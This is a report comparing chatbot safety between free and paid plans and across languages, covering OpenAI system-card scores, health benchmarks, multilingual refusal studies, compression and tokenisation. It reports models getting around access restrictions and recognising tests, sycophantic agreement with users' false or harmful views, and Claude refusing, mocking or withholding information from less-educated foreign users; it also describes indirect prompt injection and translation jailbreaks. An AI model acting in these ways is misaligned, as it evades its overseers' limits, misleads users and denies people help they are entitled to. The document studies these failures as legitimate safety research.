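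The subject still matters because so many people use the product. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the rate is the same among the 1.1 billion people who don't pay, about 770,000 of them show such signs each week. Shen and colleagues concluded that none of the versions, including the paid one, reliably gave appropriate answers.

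### Refusing harmful requests

OpenAI's August 2026 system card scores two more recent models on the same safety tests. Free users got GPT-5.6 Luna the day the card came out, and subscribers got GPT-5.6 Sol. Each score is the share of answers that don't break OpenAI's policies. OpenAI ran the tests without system-level safeguards and at the models' lowest reasoning settings, which it says cover the vast majority of use.

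| Difficult prompts about | Luna (free) | Sol (paid) |
|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| Non-violent illicit behaviour | 0.990 | 0.997 |
| Extremism | 0.925 | 0.906 |
| Hate | 0.965 | 0.982 |
| Self-harm | 0.932 | 0.934 |
| Gore | 0.865 | 0.765 |
| Sexual content | 0.974 | 0.914 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.966 | 0.922 |

Each model leads in four of the eight categories. The paid model, Sol, has a largest lead of 1.7 points, on hate, while the free model, Luna, leads by 10 points on gore and 6 on sexual content. Subscribers therefore had no general advantage on these tests.

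Some of the smaller differences between Luna and Sol are probably due to chance. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts in each category, but all six extremism scores in the card, including those of four earlier models, are consistent with a test of only 53 prompts. If so, Luna gave 49 acceptable answers and Sol gave 48. The reported gap on self-harm is 0.2 points, and chance could easily produce a gap of two points even with 1,000 prompts for each model. OpenAI checked whether each new model differed significantly from the one it replaced, but didn't report the same check between Luna and Sol.

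The sexual content scores also exaggerate the difference that users see, because they leave out OpenAI's extra filter for graphic erotic content. That filter and the other outer safeguards in the card are the same on every plan, but they are stricter for users who OpenAI thinks may be under 18.

The results for those younger users were just as close. Luna was ahead on sexual content, eating disorders and emotional reliance, and Sol was ahead on self-harm, on gore, and on age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. None of the six gaps exceeded 1.3 points. In the simulated long conversations about self-harm, the free model was one point ahead.

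These scores don't refute Shen and colleagues' result, because the two sets of tests differ in almost every respect. Shen and colleagues tested the live website a year earlier and judged whether answers were appropriate for someone with psychotic symptoms, while OpenAI checked whether answers broke a rule. A cheerful reply that treats a grandiose belief as a business plan may break no rule about dangerous content and still be completely inappropriate for such a user.

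The tests also don't account for subscribers' ability to adjust how much effort the model puts into an answer. Sol came with a slider for this, while free users got a simpler Think button. Someone with a serious question may well choose more effort than OpenAI's safety tests used. More reasoning could make either model safer or less safe, so the scores are a better guide to typical use than to the most important conversations.

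### Health questions and factual errors

Sol's advantage is more consistent on tests of knowledge and judgement. OpenAI gave both models four versions of HealthBench, in which doctors list what a good answer should include or avoid. The score is roughly the share of available points that an answer earns. The Consensus version uses only especially important criteria that doctors agreed on. HealthBench Professional tests the kinds of task clinicians use chatbots for.

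| Test | Luna (free) | Sol (paid) | Sol's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 53.3 | 55.0 | 1.7 |
| HealthBench Hard | 28.7 | 31.4 | 2.7 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 94.8 | 95.5 | 0.7 |
| HealthBench Professional | 44.1 | 54.0 | 9.9 |

Sol leads on all four, but the only large gap is on clinicians' tasks. A patient's question about a toothache is closer to those in the ordinary HealthBench, where the difference is under two points. The larger gap may matter more to patients with complicated questions, such as someone with several illnesses trying to understand a specialist's letter. It would probably most affect a nurse in a poor clinic who relies on free ChatGPT. These scores don't measure how often answers are dangerous, since an answer can lose points for leaving out something useful.

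The results of OpenAI's tests for factual errors were also mixed. Sol made roughly 60% fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, the previous default, on all three sets of prompts. Luna matched this on difficult medical, legal and financial questions, but made only about 30% fewer errors on general factual questions and on conversations that users had flagged as wrong.

Luna made about 75% more factual errors than Sol on general questions, but apparently no more on high-stakes ones. That is the opposite of what one would expect from the HealthBench Professional scores. This may be because a model can avoid false statements and still fail a difficult clinical task, for example by missing a drug interaction or not asking for a test result. As for unequal safety, the apparently equal error rate on high-stakes questions is good news, because mistakes on those questions are the most likely to hurt someone.

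### When the free model matched the paid ones

On 18 June, seven weeks before that card, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 Instant, then the free model, performed about as well as the company's frontier Thinking models on its most challenging health tests. It also said that more than 230 million people asked ChatGPT about health and wellness each week.

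OpenAI also compared the free model with doctors. Physicians wrote answers for representative health conversations, with unlimited time and access to the internet but no AI. A separate panel of physicians then compared these with answers from GPT-5.5 Instant and older models, reviewing 3,500 answers in all. They rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers higher on every criterion, including accuracy, completeness and how much the answer helped with decisions. They also found that it was less likely than the doctors to miss warning signs or a needed referral, fail to ask for missing context, or fail to adapt its advice to local healthcare.

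This favours the free plan, since a model can be worse than the paid one and still give better answers in writing than a doctor. But OpenAI ran the comparison itself and doesn't say in its account whether the panel knew which answers came from a model. Writing replies is also only part of a doctor's work. A doctor can examine a swollen jaw or hear that a patient is short of breath, and so get information that isn't in the chat.

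Free and paid users were no longer equal on health once subscribers got Sol on 9 July, the date of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) repeated the June claim, adding the words "at the time of evaluation", and called Sol the company's strongest model yet for health. In the August figures, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 38.4 on HealthBench Professional, 15.6 points below Sol. The gap fell to 9.9 points when free users moved to Luna.

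The July announcement introduced Health, a feature that lets ChatGPT use a person's medical records and Apple Health data with their permission. OpenAI offered it to signed-in adults in the United States on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. Users on every plan could connect the same records, but for the first two weeks, free users had those records interpreted by GPT-5.5 Instant and subscribers by Sol.

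Letting users connect their medical records probably makes the difference between models more important. OpenAI says that Sol is better at reasoning across complex details, and medical records contain many of them. Compared with a short, common question, such as whether two tablets are safe together, a question about ten years of test results, diagnoses and prescriptions is much closer to the clinicians' tasks on which Luna fell furthest behind.

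Many of the poorest users can't use Health. It is available only in the United States, the records must come from American healthcare providers, and Apple Health requires an Apple device. These users can still ask health questions in an ordinary chat, which most people seem to prefer. Among early testers, more than 70% of health conversations were outside the separate health section that OpenAI first built.

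### Why the HealthBench figures differ

OpenAI has published many HealthBench scores for its free, paid and downloadable models, and some of the scores seem to contradict each other. For example, the larger gpt-oss model, which is free to download, scored 57.6 in 2025, while Sol, which subscribers pay for, scored 55.0 a year later. Taken at face value, these scores mean the free model was better.

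Part of the explanation is an adjustment for length. A longer answer has more chances to include something on the doctors' list, so a model can raise its score by writing more. OpenAI now corrects for this with

$$S_{\text{adjusted}} = S_{\text{raw}} - k \times \frac{L - 2000}{500}$$

where *L* is the average length of an answer in characters and *k* is 2.99 for HealthBench and 1.47 for HealthBench Professional. Luna's answers on the professional test averaged 2,920 characters. That is 920 over the limit, which costs it 2.7 points and lowers its raw score from 46.8 to 44.1. On the ordinary HealthBench, Sol's short answers raised its score from 52.1 to 55.0.

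The 2025 score for gpt-oss is not adjusted for length, and OpenAI measured it at the model's highest reasoning setting. OpenAI warns that its data, graders and methods change over time, so scores from different system cards generally can't be compared directly. A gap between Luna and Sol in the same card is therefore much better evidence than a gap between scores from different cards. The length adjustment hardly affects the August comparison, since Sol leads by 9.8 points on the professional test without it and 9.9 with it.

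The June claim of equality is also compatible with the August gap, and the arrival of Sol explains most of the change. In June, OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 Thinking and combined the scores from several health tests, which can hide a large gap on one of them. In August, it compared newer models and reported each test separately.

### GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol

OpenAI released the next pair of models on 7 October with a joint card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). According to 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, both resisted multi-turn jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every level of attacker effort tested. On this measure, free users in October had a more robust model than subscribers had in August.

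Sol, the paid model, still resisted prompt injection better than Luna, the free one. Sol blocked 97.1% of indirect attacks, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads, and Luna blocked 95.8%. In a related test of whether a user can override the system's instructions, Sol scored 99.99% and Luna scored 99.79%.

The order was reversed in a test of whether the models respect access restrictions. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol got around the restrictions in 28% of cases and Luna in 15.9%. OpenAI noted that the models increasingly recognise that they are being tested, and sometimes mistake an ordinary restriction for a prompt injection attack. It is therefore unclear how well these rates predict the models' behaviour in real use.

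A free model may also be less dangerous because it is less capable. On ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, the reported scores are 82.6% for Sol and 44.7% for Luna. If both models agreed to help with an attack equally often, Sol's help would probably be more useful to the attacker. Refusal rates don't measure this difference in risk to third parties.

Teenagers on the free plan may have lost some protection in October. One of OpenAI's tests for users under 18 checks whether the model avoids encouraging emotional dependence on it. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.927 and GPT-6 Luna scored 0.734, according to 华尔街见闻's *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026), an article from a Chinese financial news site. The share of failing answers rose from 7.3% to 26.6%. The article also reports lower scores on self-harm, gore and sexual content.

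The decline between the two versions of the free model is too large to dismiss, and it affected the model that a teenager without a subscription gets by default. But comparing two free versions doesn't show that subscribers' children were better protected. OpenAI also builds these tests from difficult cases, so the result doesn't mean that a quarter of ordinary conversations with teenagers went wrong.

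The new models also write much longer answers. On HealthBench Professional, Luna's average went from 2,920 to 5,289 characters and Sol's from 2,894 to 4,360, so free users now get health answers about 20% longer than subscribers do. Under the August formula, Luna would lose 9.7 points for length and Sol 6.9, so raw scores would overstate the free model's performance relative to Sol by almost three points. Someone using a small screen or reading in a second language can also more easily miss the sentence telling them to go to hospital in a 5,000-character answer than in a 3,000-character one.

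OpenAI has published more cards since then, but none covers a new Luna. *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from 26 October, covers GPT-6.1 Terra, and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from 17 November, covers GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. The earlier October card is still the latest to test the free and paid models together, but since the move to GPT-6.2 it no longer describes what subscribers get.

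### Teenagers and people without an account

OpenAI runs the safety tests in its system cards without the outer safeguards, so the results can't show how well the finished product protects users. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) tested the product itself. The institute, part of the children's media organisation Common Sense Media, ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a mode for teenagers on 18 August. It gets money from philanthropy and industry, including companies whose products it tests.

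After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals the institute judged necessary, but in OpenAI's August tests for users under 18, both Luna and Sol scored about 0.98 on self-harm. Both results can be right, because a sympathetic reply that never mentions a helpline or a trusted adult may comply with OpenAI's policy but would fail the institute's test. Scores for avoiding forbidden content are therefore a poor measure of whether someone in a crisis gets help.

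The institute found that some protections got worse after the launch of teen mode, and it treated the before-and-after comparison as a natural experiment. But it ran the earlier tests in July and early August, and OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default models on 6 August, so some of the changes the institute attributes to teen mode may have come from the new models. The assessment describes ChatGPT as available on free and paid plans but doesn't report separate results for them.

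Some safeguards depend on having an account, and even on the account's history. The institute's testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new teen accounts linked to a parent's, and the parents' accounts received no alert. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. OpenAI's age prediction also relies on account information, such as how old the account is and when the person uses it. In the institute's tests, accounts registered to adults never switched to teen mode, even after the user claimed to be 13.

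People who use ChatGPT without signing in can't be linked to a parent's account, and OpenAI has less history from which to estimate their age or notice a worsening crisis. Shen and colleagues tested this group as "Free". For the outer safeguards, having an account may therefore matter more than paying. An account costs nothing, but someone who shares a phone with relatives or fears leaving a record may have good reasons not to use one.

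### Other companies' free and paid models

Almost all of this evidence concerns ChatGPT. The closest evidence for Anthropic and Google is that Claude Haiku did better than the larger Claude Opus on Moore and colleagues' relationship measures, and that Gemini's app and API had similar results in the McGill audit. Neither result suggests that a cheaper model must be less safe, but they also don't show how the free versions of Claude and Gemini compare with the paid ones.

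A comparison by the AI safety project Failure-First is weaker evidence. It appeared to show a general difference between free and paid models, but the project issued a correction saying that the difference depended on the model and sometimes went the other way. That fits OpenAI's August scores, where the direction of the difference varied by category.

A better test would give the same prompts in the same week to someone without an account, someone on a free plan and a subscriber, using each company's own app. It would also need to be much larger than Shen and colleagues' study, which had 158 answers from each version. Researchers would need about 2,200 answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between unsafe answer rates of 5% and 7%. A gap of two percentage points could affect many people who ask about serious symptoms, and no published comparison is large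 enough to rule one out.

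## What language adds to the gap

Two people using the same model on the same plan can get different protection if they write in different languages. According to the third premise, this widens the safety gap because many people who depend on free or small models write in languages for which developers have little text. Small open-weight models fit this premise well. In one test, three of them refused half as many harmful requests in such languages as in well-covered ones. The pattern is less clear for hosted models. In a study of 61 hosted model versions, English was the least safe language for 22.

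### Why English safety training may not carry over

Researchers often sort languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. For example, *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) calls a language high-resource if it makes up more than 1% of the archive and low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1%. The number of speakers doesn't reliably predict this share. Arabic has about 335 million speakers but accounts for less than 0.5% of web content, according to *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026), which was published at the machine learning conference ICML and reviews 207 studies.

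Safety training needs examples of harmful requests and good refusals, which are even scarcer than ordinary text. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a separate review of 50 studies, lists the shortage of answers ranked by native speakers as one reason for weak safeguards. Developers can translate English examples instead, but a poor translation may lose the meaning that made the example harmful. Careful filtering helps, since 40,000 filtered Hindi translations worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones.

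Teaching a safe model a new language can also weaken its safeguards, even if all the new text is harmless, according to one of the studies in that review. Services such as Jacaranda Health's, which adapt an open model to a local language, therefore have good reason to check afterwards that the model still refuses harmful requests.

Another problem arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People can't rate every answer, so developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and the chat model learns to write answers that score well. Lucas and colleagues report that reward models picked the better answer 63% to 66% of the time in high-resource languages but 49% to 50% of the time in low-resource ones, which is no better than chance. A reward model that is right 65% of the time still steers the chat model toward better answers overall, but at 50%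 its correct and incorrect choices cancel out.

The effect shows in harmful-answer rates for Llama 2 before and after safety training.

| Languages | Before | After | Share of harmful answers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource | 77.4% | 35.6% | 54% |
| Low-resource | 80.4% | 57.0% | 29% |

The untrained model was about equally harmful in high-resource and low-resource languages, so most of the gap appeared because safety training worked better in high-resource ones. But training also helped in low-resource languages, so some safe behaviour probably carried over.

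Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that their main figures come largely from one 2024 study and need replication. Only 18 of the 207 studies they reviewed tested low-resource languages in any depth. They also argue that developers must build safety into a model's first stage of training because later training can't make up for missing text. Their own experiment gives this only limited support, because later training nearly closed the accuracy gap between English dialects, though they tested only one language. Twenty safety classifiers initially judged harmful content correctly 82.8% of the time in Standard American English and 67.1% across 50 other dialects. Extra training on the dialects cut the overall gap to 0.2 points or less, although the classifiers still missed harmful content about 6 points more often for six communities.

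### Detecting harm without refusing

When a model answers a harmful request in Khmer, it may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected the harm but still not refused. In June 2026, Aziz and colleagues found evidence of the second problem. They tested three open-weight models on harmful and harmless requests in 23 languages, six of them low-resource: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

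| Model | Harmful requests refused, high-resource languages | Harmful requests refused, low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 28.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 32.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 70.3% |

Refusals fell from 87.9% to 43.9% on average. In seven languages between the two groups, including Arabic, Korean and Hindi, the average was 78.9%, so most of the drop came in the languages with the least text.

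To see whether the models detected harm, the researchers looked at their internal activity, which is a long list of numbers *h(x)* for each request *x*. They averaged these numbers over harmful requests (*μ_H*) and over harmless ones (*μ_N*), using only high-resource languages. The difference between the averages gives a direction *v*, and each request then gets a harm score *s(x)*:

$$v = \frac{\mu_H - \mu_N}{\lVert \mu_H - \mu_N \rVert}, \qquad s(x) = h(x) \cdot v$$

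This score still separated harmful from harmless requests in low-resource languages, even in some cases where the model rarely refused. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request had at least an 85% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

But harmful requests in low-resource languages had lower scores. Suppose a model tends to refuse when the score is above 3. In English, harmful requests might score about 5 and harmless ones about 1. If the scores in Khmer were 2.5 and −1.5, the two kinds of request would be just as easy to tell apart, but the model would answer both. Aziz and colleagues tested this explanation by adding the direction *v* to the models' activity. Refusals rose in many low-resource settings, though they required a larger addition than in English. The models still answered some requests, so low scores don't explain every failure. Similarly,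 some of Kadadekar's compressed models had stopped refusing although their refusal direction was almost intact.

This suggests a fairly easy repair. The researchers trained a small classifier on the model's internal activity and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. When the classifier detected harm, the software strengthened the harm direction, and otherwise it removed that direction. The difference between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests rose from about 34 points to 54.5. The repair doesn't require retraining, because the weights stay the same. But it does require access to the model's internal activity, which the maker of an offline app has and a customer of a hosted model usually doesn't.

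### When English is the weaker language

Much of the concern about language began with a 2023 experiment on GPT-4, a hosted model. Lemofouet and colleagues report that it complied with 79% of harmful requests translated into low-resource languages and with fewer than 15% of those in high-resource ones. The 79% combines attempts in several languages, so the rate for any one of them was lower. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, found that by May 2026 plain translation no longer had this effect on the hosted models they tested.

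In the same month, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) published a much larger study, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* They took 315 requests from MultiJail, a collection of harmful prompts in ten languages, and sent each request ten times in every language to 61 model configurations, which produced 1.9 million responses. The configurations came from only 16 models, run with different settings for how randomly they choose words. Most of the models were small and cheap, such as GPT-4.1 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. GPT-5.2 judged whether each response was safe, and two people who checked 300 responses agreed with it at least 93% of the time.

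A single failure rate can't show why a model fails more often in one language. The researchers therefore used a statistical method from school testing, which separates a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions. For model *j*, prompt *i* and language *L*, the chance of a safe response is

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big)$$

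The four main factors are:

- *θ*, the model's general robustness
- *β*, the hardness of the prompt
- *γ*, the difficulty of the language across all models and prompts
- *τ*, the extra difficulty of this particular prompt in this language

The term *δ* adjusts a model's robustness for each language, and *α* measures how sharply a prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. *δ*, *γ* and *τ* are zero for English because it is the baseline.

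Suppose *θ* is 1.5, *β* is −1 and *α* is 1. In English the sum is 2.5, which gives a 92% chance of a safe response. If the model is 0.3 less robust in Swahili and the language adds 0.3 of difficulty, the chance falls to 87%. For a prompt that also has a *τ* of 2 in Swahili, it falls to 48%, which an average over all prompts could easily hide.

English was the least safe language overall and for 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 of Grok's, all 4 of DeepSeek's and 2 of Claude's 5. Grok gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. These results go against the usual claim that safeguards get weaker as a language gets rarer. The GPT family, by contrast, often had its highest rates of unsafe responses in Swahili or Javanese.

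Many of the 22 configurations are the same few models at different settings, so their results aren't independent. When Zhang and colleagues kept one configuration of each model, English was the least safe language for 6 of 16 models, almost the same share as across all 22 configurations. Failure to understand rare languages doesn't explain the result either. In a follow-up check, only 2.2% of the Grok responses showed incomprehension, and correcting for them changed the rates by less than one point.

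The prompts could also affect the result, since they were written to work in English. With a second collection, XSafety, English was again the weaker language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53. However, eight of these were GPT configurations that had not shown the pattern before, and eight Grok configurations no longer showed it. The second test confirms that English is sometimes the weaker language, but suggests that the result for a particular model depends partly on the prompts.

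Speakers of rare languages don't always get worse protection from hosted models. Whether they do depends on the model. Grok was safer in Bengali than in English, and the McGill audit found that attacks on Gemini succeeded more often in English than in French. A model's general robustness can also matter more than the language. Bengali was Grok's safest language, but its rate there was still about twice the 6.6% that the least safe GPT configuration averaged across all ten languages, so Bengali speakers using Grok were not well protected.

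The study did find some problems that were worse in low-resource languages. Models given the same prompt ten times in these languages more often gave both safe and unsafe responses. In Javanese, 44% of prompts were harder than the language's general difficulty would predict, compared with 34% in Swahili and 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Many of the worst cases involved theft or weapons.

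Some of those cases are errors in the test. In the Bengali version, a request to hot-wire a car became a question about how to warm one up, so a helpful response is harmless. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in *τ*, but bad translations were much more common among its highest values. Native speakers reviewed 30 well-translated prompts with extreme values and found a cultural mismatch in 12, such as a reference to American social security numbers. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 English prompts as harmless or mostly harmless. The study covers only hosted models, so it doesn't contradict the large drop that Aziz and colleagues found in open-weight ones.

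### Compression in other languages

Most people who run a local model use a compressed copy, but almost all the compression tests described earlier were in English. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, from January 2026, tested three models on MultiJail prompts in English, Korean and Arabic. The table shows the share of safe responses before compression and the change in percentage points after each of two 4-bit compression methods.

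| Model | Language | Original | GPTQ | AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | English | 92.9% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Gemma 7B | Korean | 50.9% | −7.0 | −5.6 |
| Gemma 7B | Arabic | 57.1% | −1.4 | −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | English | 83.3% | −4.6 | −2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Korean | 15.2% | −8.4 | −5.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arabic | 31.9% | −16.5 | −7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | English | 87.1% | −0.1 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Korean | 81.3% | −6.8 | −1.1 |
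| Qwen2.5-7B | Arabic | 81.4% | −9.1 | −3.8 |

Across the six compressed copies, safe responses fell by an average of 0.9 points in English, 5.7 in Korean and 6.5 in Arabic. Someone who tested Qwen's GPTQ copy only in English would have found almost no change and missed a 9-point drop in Arabic. Most changes at 8 bits were smaller, though with one 8-bit method, Llama's safe responses in Arabic fell by 5.4 points.

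One possible reason is that more responses in these languages are borderline, so the same rounding error changes more of them. Another is that AWQ and GPTQ usually rely on English sample text, which may leave larger errors in weights that matter mainly for other languages. The study doesn't show which explanation is right.

The choice of model matters more than compression. Before any compression, Llama was 68 points less safe in Korean than in English, while Qwen was only 6 points less safe. A Korean speaker would be much safer with a compressed Qwen than with an uncompressed Llama.

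These results don't show what compression does in a truly low-resource language, because Korean and Arabic both have a moderate amount of text online. The effect could be larger there, or it could look smaller because the uncompressed model already refuses so little. Llama's Korean score, for example, could fall by at most 15 points, and GPTQ removed more than half of that.

The study also measured social bias. On one test of stereotypes, compression changed the scores more in English than in French. The evidence that compression affects other languages more than English is therefore stronger for refusals than for bias.

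The study also offers a way to protect the weights that matter most. It gives each weight *w* a safety score

$$S(w) = I_{\text{safe}}(w) - \lambda\, I_{\text{general}}(w)$$

Here *I* is the average squared gradient over a set of examples, which measures how strongly small changes in a weight affect the model's performance on them. The first set contains safety examples, the second contains ordinary instructions, and *λ* sets how much the second counts. A weight scores highly if it matters for safety but not much for ordinary instructions. The method adds a similar score for fairness, keeps the top 60% of weights at 16 bits and compresses the rest to 4 bits.

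The method improved on ordinary AWQ in Korean and Arabic for all three models, even though all its safety examples were in English. Llama's share of safe responses rose from 9.6% to 66.1% in Korean and from 24.7% to 89.1% in Arabic. These scores are far above the uncompressed model's, which is strange because the method is supposed to preserve that model's behaviour. Rounding the other 40% of the weights must have made Llama more cautious, and some of the gain may be over-refusal.

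Like the AWQ variant of Q-resafe, this method needs about 11 bits per weight, too many for most cheap phones. Keeping only 20% of the weights at 16 bits would reduce that to about 6.4 bits. At that level, Llama still resisted harmful requests better than the original model did, but the test was in English.

### Wrong answers and too much agreement

Refusal tests miss the errors that mainly hurt the user. Jordan News' *The AI Safety Problem That Isn't Getting Enough Attention* describes a machine translation in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous pesticides". In Hausa, OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model presented toxic local products as safe for people, according to a study cited by Lemofouet and colleagues. These are single examples, so they don't show how often such errors happen. That will be hard to measure, because AI still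 can't be systematically tested for safety in most low-resource languages, according to *Building Safer AI for All Languages* (Song, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a report by the UN Development Programme and the Korea AI Safety Institute.

A model can also harm users by agreeing with them when they are wrong. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured this in 38 languages with six open-weight models of 7 to 24 billion parameters. For each prompt, they wrote one reply that agreed with the user's false, biased or harmful view and one that disagreed or refused, then checked which reply the model assigned a higher probability. The "least covered" languages in the table are five that hardly appear in the data used to train chat models, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese.

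| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Least covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

The models agreed more in the least covered languages, and the increase was about as large for dangerous topics, such as illegal activities, as for harmless ones. A model that couldn't tell the two replies apart would score about 50%, and several of the highest figures are close to that, so they may reflect confusion more than a tendency to agree. But confusion doesn't explain why several models passed 70% on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao.

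Gemma 3 and the Indian model Sarvam-M did about as well in the low-resource group, which includes Hindi, Tamil and Urdu, as in high-resource languages. Their developers had made a particular effort to cover Indian languages. But Sarvam-M did almost as badly as Mistral in languages outside its focus. A small model can therefore work well in a low-resource language if its developer has put work into that language.

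### How the model treats the asker

Leading models cover only a small fraction of the world's languages, as *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025) notes. Many people therefore have to write to a chatbot in a second language, often English. This avoids the gap between languages, but a model can still treat two people differently when both ask the same question in English.

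For *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara at MIT tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on 1,000 school science questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions, all in English and multiple-choice. They put a short biography of the person asking before each question, varying the person's schooling, command of English and country of origin, and compared the results with a control that had no biography.

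On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for people with less schooling and for non-native speakers. Accuracy fell most for people in both groups. On the science questions, Claude again did significantly worse for less educated people, while GPT-4's small decline could have been due to chance. MIT News' *AI chatbots provide less-accurate information to vulnerable users* therefore wrongly reports significant drops for all three models on both sets of questions.

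Country of origin had less consistent effects. Among highly educated people, Claude did worse for Iranians on both sets, but GPT-4 and Llama showed essentially no differences between Americans, Iranians and Chinese. The effect of origin was larger for people with little schooling.

Claude refused almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users with weaker English, compared with 3.6% in the control condition. The other two models refused such users no more often than anyone else. Claude's refusals to less educated users were condescending or mocking in 44% of cases, and sometimes imitated broken English. It also withheld information from some less educated users from Iran or Russia on topics including anatomy, women's health and drugs. A woman asking about contraception could therefore be denied information that the model would give to someone else.

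In the formula, *f* then depends on the user as well as on the model and language. A better plan or a newer phone wouldn't necessarily remove such a gap. Llama, by far the smallest of the three, was less accurate overall, but it didn't share Claude's pattern of refusals. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that human feedback may be partly responsible, because raters who know little about a topic tend to reward answers that confirm what they already believe.

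The study used models from 2024, and its invented biographies may exaggerate stereotypes. Few people start a conversation with a chatbot by stating their schooling and nationality. But many chatbots now store details from earlier conversations, and a user's spelling and grammar may also hint at their background. Researchers would need to repeat the test with current models and real messages to find out how much of the effect remains.

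### More tokens for the same sentence

Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers choose a model's list of tokens largely by how often each piece appears in the training data, so common English words usually get their own token. Words in less common languages, especially in other scripts, often split into several tokens. As a result, the same sentence can cost up to 5.6 times as much to process, according to a 2023 study that Lucas and colleagues cite. Song and colleagues put the maximum at about five times and say speakers of these languages face a "double tax" because they pay more for a worse service.

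Shah and colleagues found that the general-purpose models in their study tended to agree with users more in languages whose words split into more tokens. They consider this splitting a cause of weaker safety, but a language with little training data usually has both a poor set of tokens and few safety examples, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

Extra tokens also use up a free allowance sooner if the provider measures it in tokens. Suppose a small health service can use 100,000 free tokens a day, and a typical question and answer takes 400 tokens in English. The service could answer 250 questions a day in English, but only 50 in a language that needs five times as many tokens. To save money, its operator might switch to a smaller model or leave out a second model that checks the answers. A limit on the number of messages doesn't have this effect, and ChatGPT's free plan no longer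 limits text chats.

On a phone, more tokens mean slower answers and more memory for each conversation. A model can also process only a limited number of tokens at once. With a limit of 8,000, it could process 20 of these English exchanges but only four in the other language. In a long conversation in that language, the model could therefore lose access to a user's message about wanting to die much sooner.

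## When a difference in safety is unfair

Better measurements can't settle the fourth premise, that a safety gap between richer and poorer users is unfair. It is hard to call the gap unfair if the only alternative to a weak free model is no model at all, but a company has little excuse for a gap that it could close cheaply and that its users don't know about. The standards moral philosophers have developed for judging unequal shares of money or health also work for safety.

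### Three standards

If a free model gives unsafe answers 5% of the time and a paid model does so 2% of the time, the simplest complaint is that free users are less safe than subscribers. *Equality or Priority?* (Parfit, 1995) separates two reasons for making this complaint. Telic egalitarians think it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others, so they would regret the gap even if it were an accident, for example because rounding happened to damage the copies on cheap phones. Deontic egalitarians object only if someone has acted unjustly, so they would ask who made the free model worse, and why.

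In his 1987 article *Equality as a Moral Ideal*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt rejected equality as a goal and argued that what matters is whether each person has enough. In one of his examples, ten people each need five units of a resource to survive, and only 40 units exist. If they share equally, each gets four and everyone dies, but eight could survive if they got five each. By this standard, free users have a complaint only if their model's 5% failure rate is too high, and that complaint would be just as strong if the paid model also failed 5% of the time.

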